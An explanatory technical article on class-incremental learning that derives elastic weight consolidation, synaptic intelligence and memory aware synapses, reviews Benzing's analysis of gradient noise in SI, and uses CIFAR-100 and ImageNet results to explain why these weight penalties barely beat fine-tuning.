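# Why elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence fail on large label sets in class-incremental learning

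## What is class-incremental learning, and what does a network forget in it?

Class-incremental learning is a machine-learning problem in which a classifier must learn groups of classes that arrive over time. Each group and its training data form a task, and no class belongs to two tasks. A neural network trains on images of the first group, loses access to them, trains on images of the next group, and so on until the last. It must then assign a new image to one class out of all those in the sequence. Without precautions, the network loses most of its ability on earlier tasks as it trains on later ones.

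Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) are two well-known methods for preventing this loss. Both discourage changes to the weights on which earlier tasks seem to depend most. On benchmarks of 100 or 1,000 classes, however, they perform close to a network trained with no protection against forgetting. A common explanation, given for EWC in *EFC++* (Magistri, Trinci and colleagues, 2025), is that the method rates the importance of each weight separately and so estimates what the old tasks need very crudely. Testing that explanation requires knowing how a classifier reaches a decision and how researchers score it.

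The obvious alternative is to keep all the data and retrain from scratch whenever new classes appear. Companies tend to do this despite the cost (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*). Some systems cannot, such as robots with little storage and health applications where the law forbids long-term storage of patients' data (Masana, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Class-incremental learning*).

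### From an image to a class

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which contains nearly all the layers, converts the pixels into a list of numbers called features. The output layer then holds one row of weights for each class. Multiplying the features by a row's weights and adding up the products gives that class's logit, its raw score. For an image $x$ with features $f(x)$, the logit of class $k$ is $o_k = w_k \cdot f(x)$, leaving aside a constant that many networks add. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

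$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Suppose a network has learned two classes so far, Siamese and Persian, and is given a photograph of a Siamese cat. If the features are (2, 1), the Siamese row is (1, 1) and the Persian row is (0.5, 1), then the logits are 3 for Siamese and 2 for Persian, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Logits of 103 and 102 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. A logit is therefore useful only if the network has learned to set it correctly relative to the others.

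Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for classifiers is usually cross-entropy, $-\ln p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the example the loss is 0.31, and it would have been 1.31 if the cat had been a Persian. The slope of the loss with respect to a logit is $p_k - 1$ for the correct class and $p_k$ for every other class, so training on an image raises the logit of its class and lowers all the other logits in the softmax.

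When a new task arrives, the output layer gains a row for each new class, and the designer must choose which logits to include in the softmax during training. Masana and colleagues distinguish between including every class so far and including only the classes of the current task. If every class is included and the network learns dogs after cats, each dog image lowers the cat logits, and no cat images remain to raise them. Including only the current classes leaves the old classes' rows unchanged, although the feature extractor beneath them still changes. This choice affects the score of fine-tuning, the plain sequential training that researchers use as the baseline for every remedy.

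### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid, drastic loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it with simple arithmetic. They trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained it on the sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had fallen to 20%, and after fifteen rounds it got none of them right. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in models of human memory, and none of the variants he tried eliminated it.

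Researchers expected some forgetting but underestimated its scale. A new task adjusts the same weights that solve the old one, and French traces forgetting to this sharing, which also allows a network to generalise. The many small changes made for a new task do not mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, although Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had suggested in 1986 that they might, according to the chapter by van de Ven and colleagues. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it learns both when training mixes their examples.

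A network that scores poorly on an old task after new training may still retain some of what it learned. French reports that some networks which fail completely on the old material relearn it very quickly, so the weights must still have held much of it. Later work found other cases in which networks lost more of what they had learned. In class-incremental learning, a network can fail on an old class and yet keep most of what it needs to recognise it.

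### One sequence of tasks, two tests

Suppose the first task consists of Siamese and Persian cats, and the second of beagles and poodles. After training on both, the network receives the photograph of the Siamese cat again.

In task-incremental learning, the tester also supplies the task: this image comes from the cat task. The network compares only the two cat logits. In class-incremental learning, the tester supplies nothing but the image, and the network must choose among all four breeds. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, express the difference through the function that the network has to learn. With the task named, the function takes an image and a task and returns a class within that task. Without it, the function takes only an image and must return both the task and the class. (Their third type, domain-incremental learning, keeps the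 classes the same and changes the conditions, such as the weather in which a car drives.)

In the example above, suppose the photograph's features and the two cat rows stay unchanged, and training on the dogs produces a beagle row of (1.5, 1) and a poodle row of (0, 1). The logits are now 3 for Siamese, 2 for Persian, 4 for beagle and 1 for poodle. If the network chooses only between the two cats, it still predicts Siamese, with probability 0.73. If it chooses among all four classes, it predicts beagle, with probability 0.64, and the probability of Siamese drops to 0.24. The network now misclassifies the photograph even though none of the weights used for the first task have changed.

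The probability of a class is the probability of its task multiplied by the probability of the class within that task. For the Siamese cat, this is 0.32 × 0.73 ≈ 0.24. The within-task probability, 0.73, is as good as it was when the first task ended. The error is in the task probability, 0.32, which is the probability that the photograph shows a cat at all. The network never learned to estimate this because neither round of training included both cats and dogs.

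In task-incremental learning, the network is told at test time which task each input belongs to. Training a separate network for each task would therefore prevent forgetting entirely, so the challenge is to share what the tasks have in common without needing many networks. In class-incremental learning, separate networks are not enough, because something must still choose which network's prediction to use. Masana and colleagues list two kinds of problem. Drift in the weights, and in the activations they produce, harms a network in both settings. Inter-task confusion, the failure to separate classes that were never trained together, and recency bias, a tilt towards the newest classes, are specific to class-incremental learning.

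### Datasets and layouts

Most studies build their tasks by dividing an existing collection of labelled images, most commonly CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky, who distributes it, gives 500 training images and 100 test images for each of its 100 classes, and sorts the classes into 20 related groups. The other three collections come from ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. Tiny-ImageNet takes 200 of those classes at reduced size, and another subset takes 100. *On the Discrimination and Consistency for Exemplar-Free Class Incremental Learning* (2025) gives the dimensions of both. Masana and colleagues use the first 100 classes of ImageNet for the 100-class subset, while Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning*, shuffle the classes before taking 100, so two papers may use the same name for different sets of images.

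Researchers divide the classes among tasks in two main ways. One is to give every task the same number of classes, which Magistri and colleagues call "cold start" and Zhou and colleagues call "train from scratch". The other is to put about half of the classes in a large first task and divide the rest evenly among the later tasks ("warm start" or "train from half"). The table uses the versions in *EFC++* with ten incremental steps. In the warm-start version, the large first task comes before those steps, so there are eleven tasks in all.

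| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Image size in pixels | Equal split, 10 tasks | Large first task, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 | 10 per task | 50, then 5 per task |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | about 130,000 | 224 × 224 | 10 per task | 50, then 5 per task |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | 20 per task | 100, then 10 per task |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 224 × 224 | 100 per task | 500, then 50 per task |

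Versions with twenty steps are also common. On CIFAR-100, these have either 5 classes in every task or 40 in the first task and 3 in each later one. As is usual, Zhou and colleagues shuffle the class order before splitting the classes into tasks. Closely related classes therefore often land in different tasks, and the network has to separate them without having trained on them together. The network can train on a task's images any number of times, but it loses access to them when the next task begins.

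The layouts test different abilities. A network that starts with half of ImageNet can learn good features from it, so a method can do well by changing little afterwards. In an equal split that starts with ten classes of CIFAR-100, the network has too little data to learn good features at first. It must keep changing them as new classes arrive, and each change can make it forget old classes.

### Final and average accuracy

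Final accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly after the last task, counting all classes. Average accuracy takes the same measurement after every task, each time over the classes so far, and averages the results. With $A_b$ for the accuracy after task $b$ and $B$ tasks in total,

$$\text{final accuracy} = A_B, \qquad \text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} A_b .$$

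Average accuracy is nearly always higher than final accuracy, because the early measurements involve few classes. Over ten equal tasks, a network that classifies the latest task perfectly and gets everything else wrong would score 100% after the first task, 50% after the second, 33% after the third, and 10% after the last. That final 10% is the last task's share of the classes, and so the most any network can score by classifying only that task correctly. The network's average accuracy is 29%, which looks like partial success even though it has retained nothing from earlier tasks.

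The opposite network, which learns the first task perfectly and nothing afterward, gets the same 10% and 29% in the equal split, so neither measure distinguishes the two networks. With a large first task of 50 classes and ten more tasks of 5, it gets a final accuracy of 50% and an average accuracy of 70%. High scores with a large first task are therefore weak evidence that a method can learn new classes while keeping old ones, and the equal split is a harder test of doing both.

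Papers use different names for these measures. Masana and colleagues use "average accuracy" for the mean over tasks at a single moment, which equals the final accuracy at the end of training if the classes are split equally among tasks. They also don't rely on a separate measure of forgetting, the fall in a task's accuracy from its best point. In class-incremental learning, some of that fall comes from the growing number of classes to choose from, and would occur even if the network had lost nothing.

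### Three families of remedy

EWC and SI belong to the family of methods that penalise changes to weights. Both add an importance penalty to the new task's loss. This penalty grows as important weights move away from their old values.

A second family lets the weights change freely but penalises changes to the network's outputs. The usual technique is distillation, which keeps a copy of the network from before the new task, runs the new task's images through both the old copy and the network being trained, and adds a loss for differences between their probabilities for the old classes. Dividing the logits by a number above 1, called the temperature, before the softmax makes the probabilities more even, so the less likely classes count for more. At a temperature of 2, the 0.73 and 0.27 of the first example become 0.62 and 0.38. Learning without Forgetting, the best-known method of this kind,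 needs no old images, but it relies on the new images being similar enough to the old ones to show how the old copy behaves.

The remaining family of methods stores a few training examples from earlier tasks, called exemplars, and mixes them into later training. *iCaRL* (2016) brought this approach to class-incremental learning and combined it with distillation. For each class, it picks exemplars whose average features are close to the class average. It then assigns a test image to the class with the nearest exemplar average, without using the output rows. Some methods fix the number of exemplars per class, so storage grows with every task. Others fix the total, so a memory of 2,000 images holds 200 per class after the first 10 classes of CIFAR-100 and 20 per class after all 100.

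Exemplars let old and new classes appear in the same training batch. In their original form, EWC and SI store no images, so their batches contain only new classes. They keep only a copy of the weights and one importance number per weight from an old task.

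## How do elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence decide which weights matter?

EWC and SI use the stored weights and importances in the same way, through a loss of this form:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \Omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

$\theta$ stands for all the weights in the network, $\theta_i$ for one of them, $\theta_i^*$ for its value at the end of the old task and $\Omega_i$ for its importance. The sum is the importance penalty, which pulls each weight towards its old value like a spring with stiffness proportional to the weight's importance. The experimenter chooses the penalty's overall strength, $\lambda$. The two methods differ in how they calculate $\Omega_i$.

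### Deriving EWC

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Call the old task A and the new task B, with data $D_A$ and $D_B$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B \mid D_A)$$

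The left side is the quantity to maximise, the log-probability of the weights given both datasets. On the right, the first term is minus the loss on task B, summed over its images, and the last term does not depend on the weights. All the information from task A is therefore in the middle term, the posterior after task A, which serves as the prior for task B. This step is exact, but it assumes that the two datasets are independent given the weights and that one model with one set of outputs applies to both tasks.

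Nobody can calculate that posterior exactly for a large network, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it with a Gaussian centred on its peak. Near the peak $\theta^*_A$, the log posterior is roughly quadratic:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*_A)^{\top} H\,(\theta-\theta^*_A)$$

There is no linear term because the slope at a peak is zero. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior, with one row and one column per weight, and it describes the curvature. It is also the precision matrix of the Gaussian, the inverse of its covariance. If the precision is high in some direction, even a small move in that direction makes the weights much less probable given task A's data.

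The approximation assumes that training on task A reached a peak, and that the quadratic still describes the old loss wherever training on task B moves the weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect that the weights won't need to move far. Large networks have many equally good weight settings, so a good solution for task B probably lies near $\theta^*_A$.

Calculating $H$ directly is expensive, and away from an exact minimum it can have negative curvature in some directions, which would turn the penalty into a reward for moving. EWC therefore replaces it with the Fisher information matrix:

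$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\top}\right]\Big|_{\theta=\theta^*_A}$$

The Fisher information matrix is computed from old images. For each image and each possible class, the gradient of the class's log-probability is taken with respect to every network weight, and the products of all pairs of gradient entries form a matrix. These matrices are averaged over the classes in proportion to their predicted probabilities, and then over the images. The labels therefore come from the network's predictions, not the dataset.

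Computing the Fisher matrix $F$ requires only first derivatives, and the matrix never has negative curvature. Near a minimum, it equals the matrix of second derivatives only if the network can represent the data and has converged, so that its predicted probabilities match the true ones. Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, consider these conditions particularly implausible for noisy data such as recordings of brain activity. $F$ is an average per image, while the posterior reflects all of task A's images together, so $\lambda$ has to make up for the number of images. EWC also ignores the curvature of the prior that applied before task A.

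In the earlier example, the Siamese cat's features were (2, 1), and the network gave Siamese a probability of 0.73 and Persian 0.27. The diagonal entry for the weight connecting the first feature to the Siamese logit is 0.73 × 0.27 × 2² ≈ 0.79. For the weight connecting the second feature to the same logit, it is 0.73 × 0.27 × 1² ≈ 0.20, because a weight matters less when its feature is smaller. The entry that pairs the first feature's Siamese and Persian weights is −0.79, which is negative because raising one weight offsets the effect of raising the other.

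A network with a million weights has a million diagonal entries but about a trillion entries in all, too many to store. The last step of the derivation therefore sets every off-diagonal entry to zero. In the example, the 0.79 and the 0.20 remain and the −0.79 disappears. The Gaussian becomes a product of separate Gaussians, one for each weight, on the assumption that what task A requires of one weight does not depend on the others. That assumption already fails for the two cat weights. The loss for task B is now

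$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

EWC uses only the diagonal elements of the Fisher matrix and sets the off-diagonal elements to zero. Van de Ven's *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), a useful guide to calculating this matrix, mistakenly states that EWC sets the diagonal elements to zero, although the loss formula in the same text uses them.

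### One penalised update

Suppose a weight $\theta$ was 1.0 at the end of task A. The loss on task B, as a function of this weight alone, is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-3)^2$, so task B alone would move the weight to 3. Let the importance be 4, $\lambda$ be 1 and the learning rate be 0.1, and say earlier updates have moved the weight to 1.5.

The slope of task B's loss at 1.5 is −1.5. Without a penalty, the next update would raise the weight by 0.15, to 1.65. The penalty adds a slope of 4 × (1.5 − 1.0) = 2. The total slope is then 0.5, so the update lowers the weight by 0.05, to 1.45. Further updates bring it to 1.4, where the two slopes cancel. With an importance of 0.1 instead of 4, the same update would raise the weight to 1.645, and the weight would settle at about 2.82.

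The penalty has zero slope at the old value, so the first update on a new task is the same as in fine-tuning, and the penalty acts only once the weight has moved. Very large importances can also make training diverge. In this example, an importance above 19 would make each update overshoot by more than the last.

### What the first EWC experiments tested

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on Atari video games and on permuted MNIST, a set of tasks made from small images of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of all the images in its own fixed way, and the network has to recognise the digits again. With plain gradient descent, a network trained on three such tasks in turn lost accuracy on the first as it learned the others. Penalising changes to all weights equally preserved much more of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. With EWC,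 the network learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones, and its error rate grew only modestly over longer sequences of tasks.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on permuted and rotated MNIST, though EWC learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

All these tasks have the same ten labels, so the setting is domain-incremental and the network never has to add a class or compare classes from different tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also measured how much the Fisher matrices of two tasks overlapped in each layer. When the shuffling covered nearly the whole image, there was little overlap in the early layers, but the layers near the output were still used for both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues attribute this to the shared labels, which class-incremental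 learning does not have.

In the Atari experiments, an agent learned ten games chosen from a pool of 19, returning to each several times. Each game counted for at most one point, awarded for human-level play. Without EWC, the total stayed below one point out of ten. With EWC, the agent learned to play several games, although it did not match ten separate networks. Besides the EWC penalty, the agent had a separate model that inferred which game was on the screen, a few game-specific parameters in each layer, and a short-term memory of experiences for each game. Telling the agent the true game improved the score only modestly, so the inference worked well. A class-incremental classifier trained with EWC alone has no module to identify the task.

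The same paper also checks the importances directly. The researchers trained an agent on one game, added random noise to its weights and measured the damage. The agent tolerated noise better when they concentrated it on weights with low diagonal Fisher values than when they spread it evenly, so the diagonal carries information about importance. They then confined the noise to weights whose Fisher values implied no effect at all. If those values were accurate, this noise should have been harmless, but it did as much damage as the noise concentrated on low-importance weights.

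"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" interprets this result as a sign that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant, and calls its reliance on an estimate at a single point a significant weakness. If the ratings were exactly zero, missing off-diagonal entries do not explain the result. A Fisher matrix has no negative curvature, so a zero on its diagonal means that the rest of that row and column is also zero. The error would then lie in the estimate itself, which describes only very small changes around one setting of the weights. The oldest evidence of a fault in EWC therefore supports poorly estimated importances at least as well as it supports the usual explanation of missing off-diagonal entries.

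### Deriving SI

EWC calculates how important each weight is after a task ends, in a separate pass through the data. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) wanted a measure that each weight could accumulate during training. They also objected that the exact diagonal Fisher requires a gradient for every possible label, so the computation grows with the number of classes.

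SI starts from the change in the loss during one small update. If $g_k$ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight $k$, and the update changes that weight by $\delta_k$, then

$$L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta) \approx \sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

Adding up these changes over the whole of training, from time $t_0$ to time $t_1$, gives a path integral. It equals the total change in the loss, and it splits into one part for each weight:

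$$L(\theta(t_1)) - L(\theta(t_0)) = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} g(\theta(t))\cdot\theta'(t)\,dt = \sum_k \int_{t_0}^{t_1} g_k(\theta(t))\,\theta_k'(t)\,dt = -\sum_k \omega_k$$

The minus sign makes $\omega_k$ positive for a weight whose movement reduced the loss. It is that weight's contribution to learning the task.

The total drop in loss depends only on where training starts and ends, but each weight's contribution can depend on the path between them. Take a loss of $-\theta_1\theta_2$ and move both weights from 0 to 1, so that the loss falls by 1. If one weight moves first, the loss stays flat until the other moves, and the second weight gets all the credit. If they move together, each gets half. When weights interact, the split reflects the order in which they move during training as well as how much the final network depends on each one.

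A computer trains in separate steps, so SI approximates the integral with a running sum over updates:

$$\omega_k \approx -\sum_t g_k(t)\,\big[\theta_k(t+1)-\theta_k(t)\big]$$

When the task ends, SI divides this sum by the square of the distance that the weight has moved in total, $\Delta_k$:

$$\Omega_k = \frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2+\xi}$$

The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by nearly zero. With several old tasks, SI adds up their importances.

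The reason for the division is easiest to see with a single weight and a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. If training moves the weight a distance $\Delta$ to the minimum, the loss falls by $\tfrac{1}{2}h\Delta^2$, and dividing by $\Delta^2$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}h$. A penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}h$ times the squared change is then an exact copy of the old loss. For a curvature of 5 and a move from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss falls by 0.4, the squared distance is 0.16 and the importance is 2.5. (In the special case of weights that do not interact, the paper's formula omits the factor of one half that its general formula gives. The strength setting absorbs the difference.)

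The constant $\xi$ can change this considerably. Zenke and colleagues set it to 0.1 for permuted MNIST, which lowers the importance in the example to 1.54. A weight with the same curvature that moved only 0.01 would get an importance of 0.0025, about 600 times smaller, even though the old task is just as sensitive to it. With a large $\xi$, SI mostly measures how much a weight contributed to learning rather than its curvature.

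Zenke and colleagues show that, when many weights interact, the sums are proportional to the diagonal of the Hessian on average over random starting points, or when the loss curves in only one direction. For losses that are not quadratic, they expect no simple relation between the sums and the curvature at the end of training, but found the two correlated in practice.

### What the first SI experiments tested

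On permuted MNIST, SI kept accuracy high over ten tasks and performed about as well as EWC. The paper also includes tests with new classes in each task, such as split MNIST, which has five tasks of two digits each. By the end of that sequence, accuracy on the first two tasks had fallen to chance without SI but had dropped little with it.

In a harder test, a network learned all ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then five tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. Without SI, the network was less accurate on older tasks. SI made accuracy similar across tasks and raised it on every task except the last. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, the network with SI also matched or beat networks trained from scratch on a single task.

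In both tests with new classes, however, the network had a separate output layer for each task. Zenke and colleagues say they did this to keep digits from interfering with each other at the output when the labels change during training. The experiments are therefore task-incremental, and their good results don't rule out failure on the same images in class-incremental learning.

### Memory aware synapses

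Memory aware synapses (MAS), which Rahaf Aljundi and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a third method with the same kind of penalty. It rates a weight by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left|\frac{\partial\,\lVert f(x)\rVert^2}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

where $f(x)$ is the output for image $x$, $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared entries and $n$ is the number of images. The calculation needs no labels. The output can be either the probabilities or the logits, and the choice affects which weights MAS protects. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) points out that with logits, a class with a large negative score gets high importances for its output row, although its probability is close to zero.

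### Benzing's analysis of SI

The path integral requires the slope of the loss over the whole training set. Computing that at every update would be far too slow, so SI uses the slope on the current minibatch, the small random group of images that the network is training on. Zenke and colleagues recognised that the resulting noise typically makes the importances too large, so they weakened the penalty to compensate. *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (Benzing, 2020; final version 2022) showed that this noise makes up most of what SI measures.

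SI overestimates how much each update lowers the loss because it uses the same minibatch to measure the slope and to compute the update. The minibatch slope is $g+\sigma$, where $g$ is the slope over all the data and $\sigma$ is random noise with an average of zero. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 1, the update is $-(g+\sigma)$, so the loss falls by about $g(g+\sigma)$, which averages $g^2$. But SI records $(g+\sigma)^2$, which averages $g^2$ plus the variance of the noise. If the true slope is 0.4 and the minibatch slope is equally often 1.3 and −0.5, the average contribution should be 0.16, but SI records an average of (1.69 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.97. The variance is never negative, so the excess builds up over thousands of updates.

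Benzing measured this bias by comparing the summed importances with a version that takes the slope from a second, independent minibatch, so that the noise cancels on average. On permuted MNIST, the bias was five to six times as large as the rest of SI's measure, and results on CIFAR were similar. Subtracting the unbiased version from the original gives a third version that contains only the bias from noise. If SI worked because it tracked each weight's contribution to the fall in the loss, the unbiased version should do best and the bias-only version should fail.

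The comparison used ten permuted MNIST tasks and Split CIFAR, Benzing's name for the six-task CIFAR sequence from the original SI paper. The network again had separate outputs for each CIFAR task, and each method had its own tuned penalty strength. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks in per cent. Standard errors on Split CIFAR are between 0.1 and 0.3 points.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
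|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2 | 74.4 |
| SI, bias only | 97.2 | 75.1 |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3 | 72.5 |
| Second-order synapses (SOS) | 97.3 | 74.1 |
| SI, minibatches of 2,048 | 96.2 | 70.0 |
| SOS, minibatches of 2,048 | 97.1 | 74.4 |
| MAS | 97.3 | 73.7 |
| Square root of the diagonal Fisher | 97.1 | 73.5 |
| Diagonal Fisher (EWC) | 97.1 | 73.1 |

Removing the bias made SI worse, and keeping only the bias made it slightly better on Split CIFAR. The noise is useful because it is larger for some weights than for others. A weight whose slope varies widely from image to image has a large average squared slope, which is also what the diagonal Fisher measures.

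The connection to the square root comes from Adam, the optimiser that both papers used. Adam keeps a running average $v_t$ of each weight's squared minibatch slopes and divides every update by $\sqrt{v_t}$. If noise dominates, SI's sum is therefore approximately

$$\omega \propto \sum_t \frac{(g_t+\sigma_t)^2}{\sqrt{v_t}} \propto \frac{v_T}{\sqrt{v_T}} = \sqrt{v_T}$$

where $T$ is the last update. The second step assumes that the squared slopes, suitably weighted, add up to something proportional to their final running average. For small minibatches, $v_T$ is roughly proportional to the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, the version that uses the true labels. SI thus comes out near the square root of the diagonal Fisher. Two weights whose Fisher values differ by a factor of 100 would differ by a factor of only 10 under SI, so SI spreads its protection more evenly than EWC.

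The measurements largely support this. The correlation between SI's importances and $\sqrt{v_T}$ was almost 1 on permuted MNIST and about 0.9 on the first CIFAR task. It fell on later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty also influenced the updates, and recovered when Benzing weakened or removed the penalty. The square root depends on Adam, which divides its updates by $\sqrt{v_t}$. With plain gradient descent, SI adds up squared slopes instead.

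The analysis also led to the prediction that larger minibatches should damage SI, because they average out more noise and so remove the part that works. With minibatches of 2,048 images instead of 256, and longer training to keep the number of updates on the later CIFAR tasks from dropping sharply, SI fell from 74.4% to 70.0%. SOS, which Benzing designed to estimate $\sqrt{v_T}$ directly and corrected for large minibatches, still reached 74.4%. This is stronger evidence than the small differences in the first three rows, because the original account of SI gives no reason to expect such a fall.

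Memory aware synapses (MAS) turned out to be roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. When the network is confident, MAS is roughly proportional to the average absolute slope, whereas the Fisher is the average squared slope. If the slopes are normally distributed around a mean near zero, the average absolute slope is proportional to the square root of the average squared slope. The correlation between MAS and the square root of the Fisher was around 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR.

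At the usual minibatch size, all the importance measures reach between 72.5% and 75.1% accuracy on Split CIFAR, including the two that differ most in theory. Weighting the penalty by importance does help in these settings. On permuted MNIST, Benzing reached only 88% with an equal penalty on every weight, compared with 97% with EWC, SI or MAS. But the choice among these three established measures makes little difference, so replacing one with another is unlikely to substantially improve a method that performs close to fine-tuning.

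Later work has mostly built on this analysis. Peire and colleagues extended it to recordings of brain activity, where signal noise adds to minibatch noise and can inflate the importances that EWC and SI calculate. In their tests, none of the three methods beat fine-tuning by a statistically significant margin on people the network had not yet seen. Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, replaced the diagonal Fisher with Adam's running average and got comparable performance in all six settings they tried, which supports the link between the two quantities. Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, cites the square-root relation but finds that the measures have different faults on permuted MNIST. Errors in EWC's importances seemed to come from using too few images, while MAS had a small error that remained even with more images.

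The original explanation of SI is also still in use. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, derive the method from the path integral and note that under gradient descent each weight's contribution becomes a sum of squared gradients. Benzing found that noise dominates this sum when the gradients come from minibatches.

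Aryal observes that EWC, SI and MAS rely entirely on the importances to determine what to preserve. Each weight has a single importance, whether it comes from the Fisher information, a path integral or gradient noise. If two weights change together, the penalty is always the sum of the penalties for each change alone, even when the combination would harm performance on the old task far more, or not at all.

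## How do the two methods score on 100 and 1,000 classes, and is it classes or tasks that matter?

In Benzing's CIFAR tests, EWC, SI and MAS kept most of their accuracy, but the network was always given each image's task. Masana and colleagues tested all three methods with and without that information. They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes and trained, from random initialization, a ResNet-32, a small convolutional network with about half a million weights. They stored no images from earlier tasks.

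The table gives the percentage accuracy over all ten tasks at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. SI appears in the paper as PathInt, short for path integral. LwF is Learning without Forgetting, the distillation method.

| Method | Task named | Task not named |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 10.1 |
| EWC | 56.7 | 13.1 |
| SI | 53.1 | 13.6 |
| MAS | 58.6 | 13.9 |
| LwF | 76.6 | 30.2 |

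When the task is given, EWC scores 18 points higher than fine-tuning and SI 15 points higher. When the network has to choose among all 100 classes, those gains shrink to 3.0 and 3.5 points. A network trained on all ten tasks together reached 66.3%. EWC and SI close only about 5% and 6% of the gap between fine-tuning and that upper limit, while LwF closes 36%.

The three penalties differ by less than a point in the harder test. When Masana and colleagues ran the same methods with exemplars, scores varied by about two points from run to run, so the order of the three is little evidence that one works better than another.

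A network that picks the right class out of 100 would also have picked it out of the ten in the right task. So, assuming each trained network was scored in both ways, dividing the second column by the first gives the fraction of within-task successes that remain correct when the network chooses among all 100 classes. This fraction is 26% for fine-tuning, 23% for EWC, 26% for SI and 39% for LwF. EWC and SI therefore produce more within-task successes than fine-tuning does, but lose at least as large a fraction of them to classes from other tasks.

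EWC's apparent gain also depends on which version of fine-tuning it is compared with. The 10.1% comes from a version that leaves the output rows of old classes unchanged. Plain fine-tuning, which keeps training those rows without any images of their classes, ends at 7.9%. EWC's gain is about five points over plain fine-tuning, compared with about three over the other version.

Another baseline in the same study reaches 14.4%, slightly better than any of the penalties and about a point above EWC and SI. It trains the whole network on the first ten classes, freezes the feature extractor, and then trains only the new output rows for each later task. It scores higher even though its feature extractor has learned from only a tenth of the classes.

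### What EWC gains on old tasks and loses on new ones

Zhou and colleagues tested fine-tuning, EWC and LwF on CIFAR-100 with the same type of network, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with the larger ResNet-18. With ten equal tasks, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 9.1% for fine-tuning, 12.4% for EWC and 23.3% for LwF. On the ImageNet subset, it was 9.3%, 11.1% and 33.1%. LwF, which uses distillation, has a much larger lead on the ImageNet subset, but EWC stays within a few points of fine-tuning on both datasets.

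Two other measurements in that study, forgetting and intransigence, help explain why EWC gains so little. Forgetting is the fall in a task's accuracy from its best point to the end of training, averaged over the old tasks. Intransigence is how far a network's accuracy on each new task falls below that of a network trained on all the data so far. It can be negative, because a network that predicts only the newest classes can be more accurate on them than the network trained on all the data.

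On CIFAR-100 with ten equal tasks, fine-tuning forgets 88 points and EWC forgets 73, an improvement of 15.5 points before rounding. But EWC also learns each new task 10.6 points less well than fine-tuning does. What remains of an old task at the end is roughly what the network learned minus what it forgot, so EWC finishes about 5 points higher on old tasks and about 11 points lower on the last one. Nine of the ten tasks are old, which gives

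$$0.9 \times 4.9 - 0.1 \times 10.6 \approx 3.3$$

That matches the difference between the final accuracies of 12.4% and 9.1%. EWC protects old tasks on CIFAR-100, but most of the reduction in forgetting comes from learning less.

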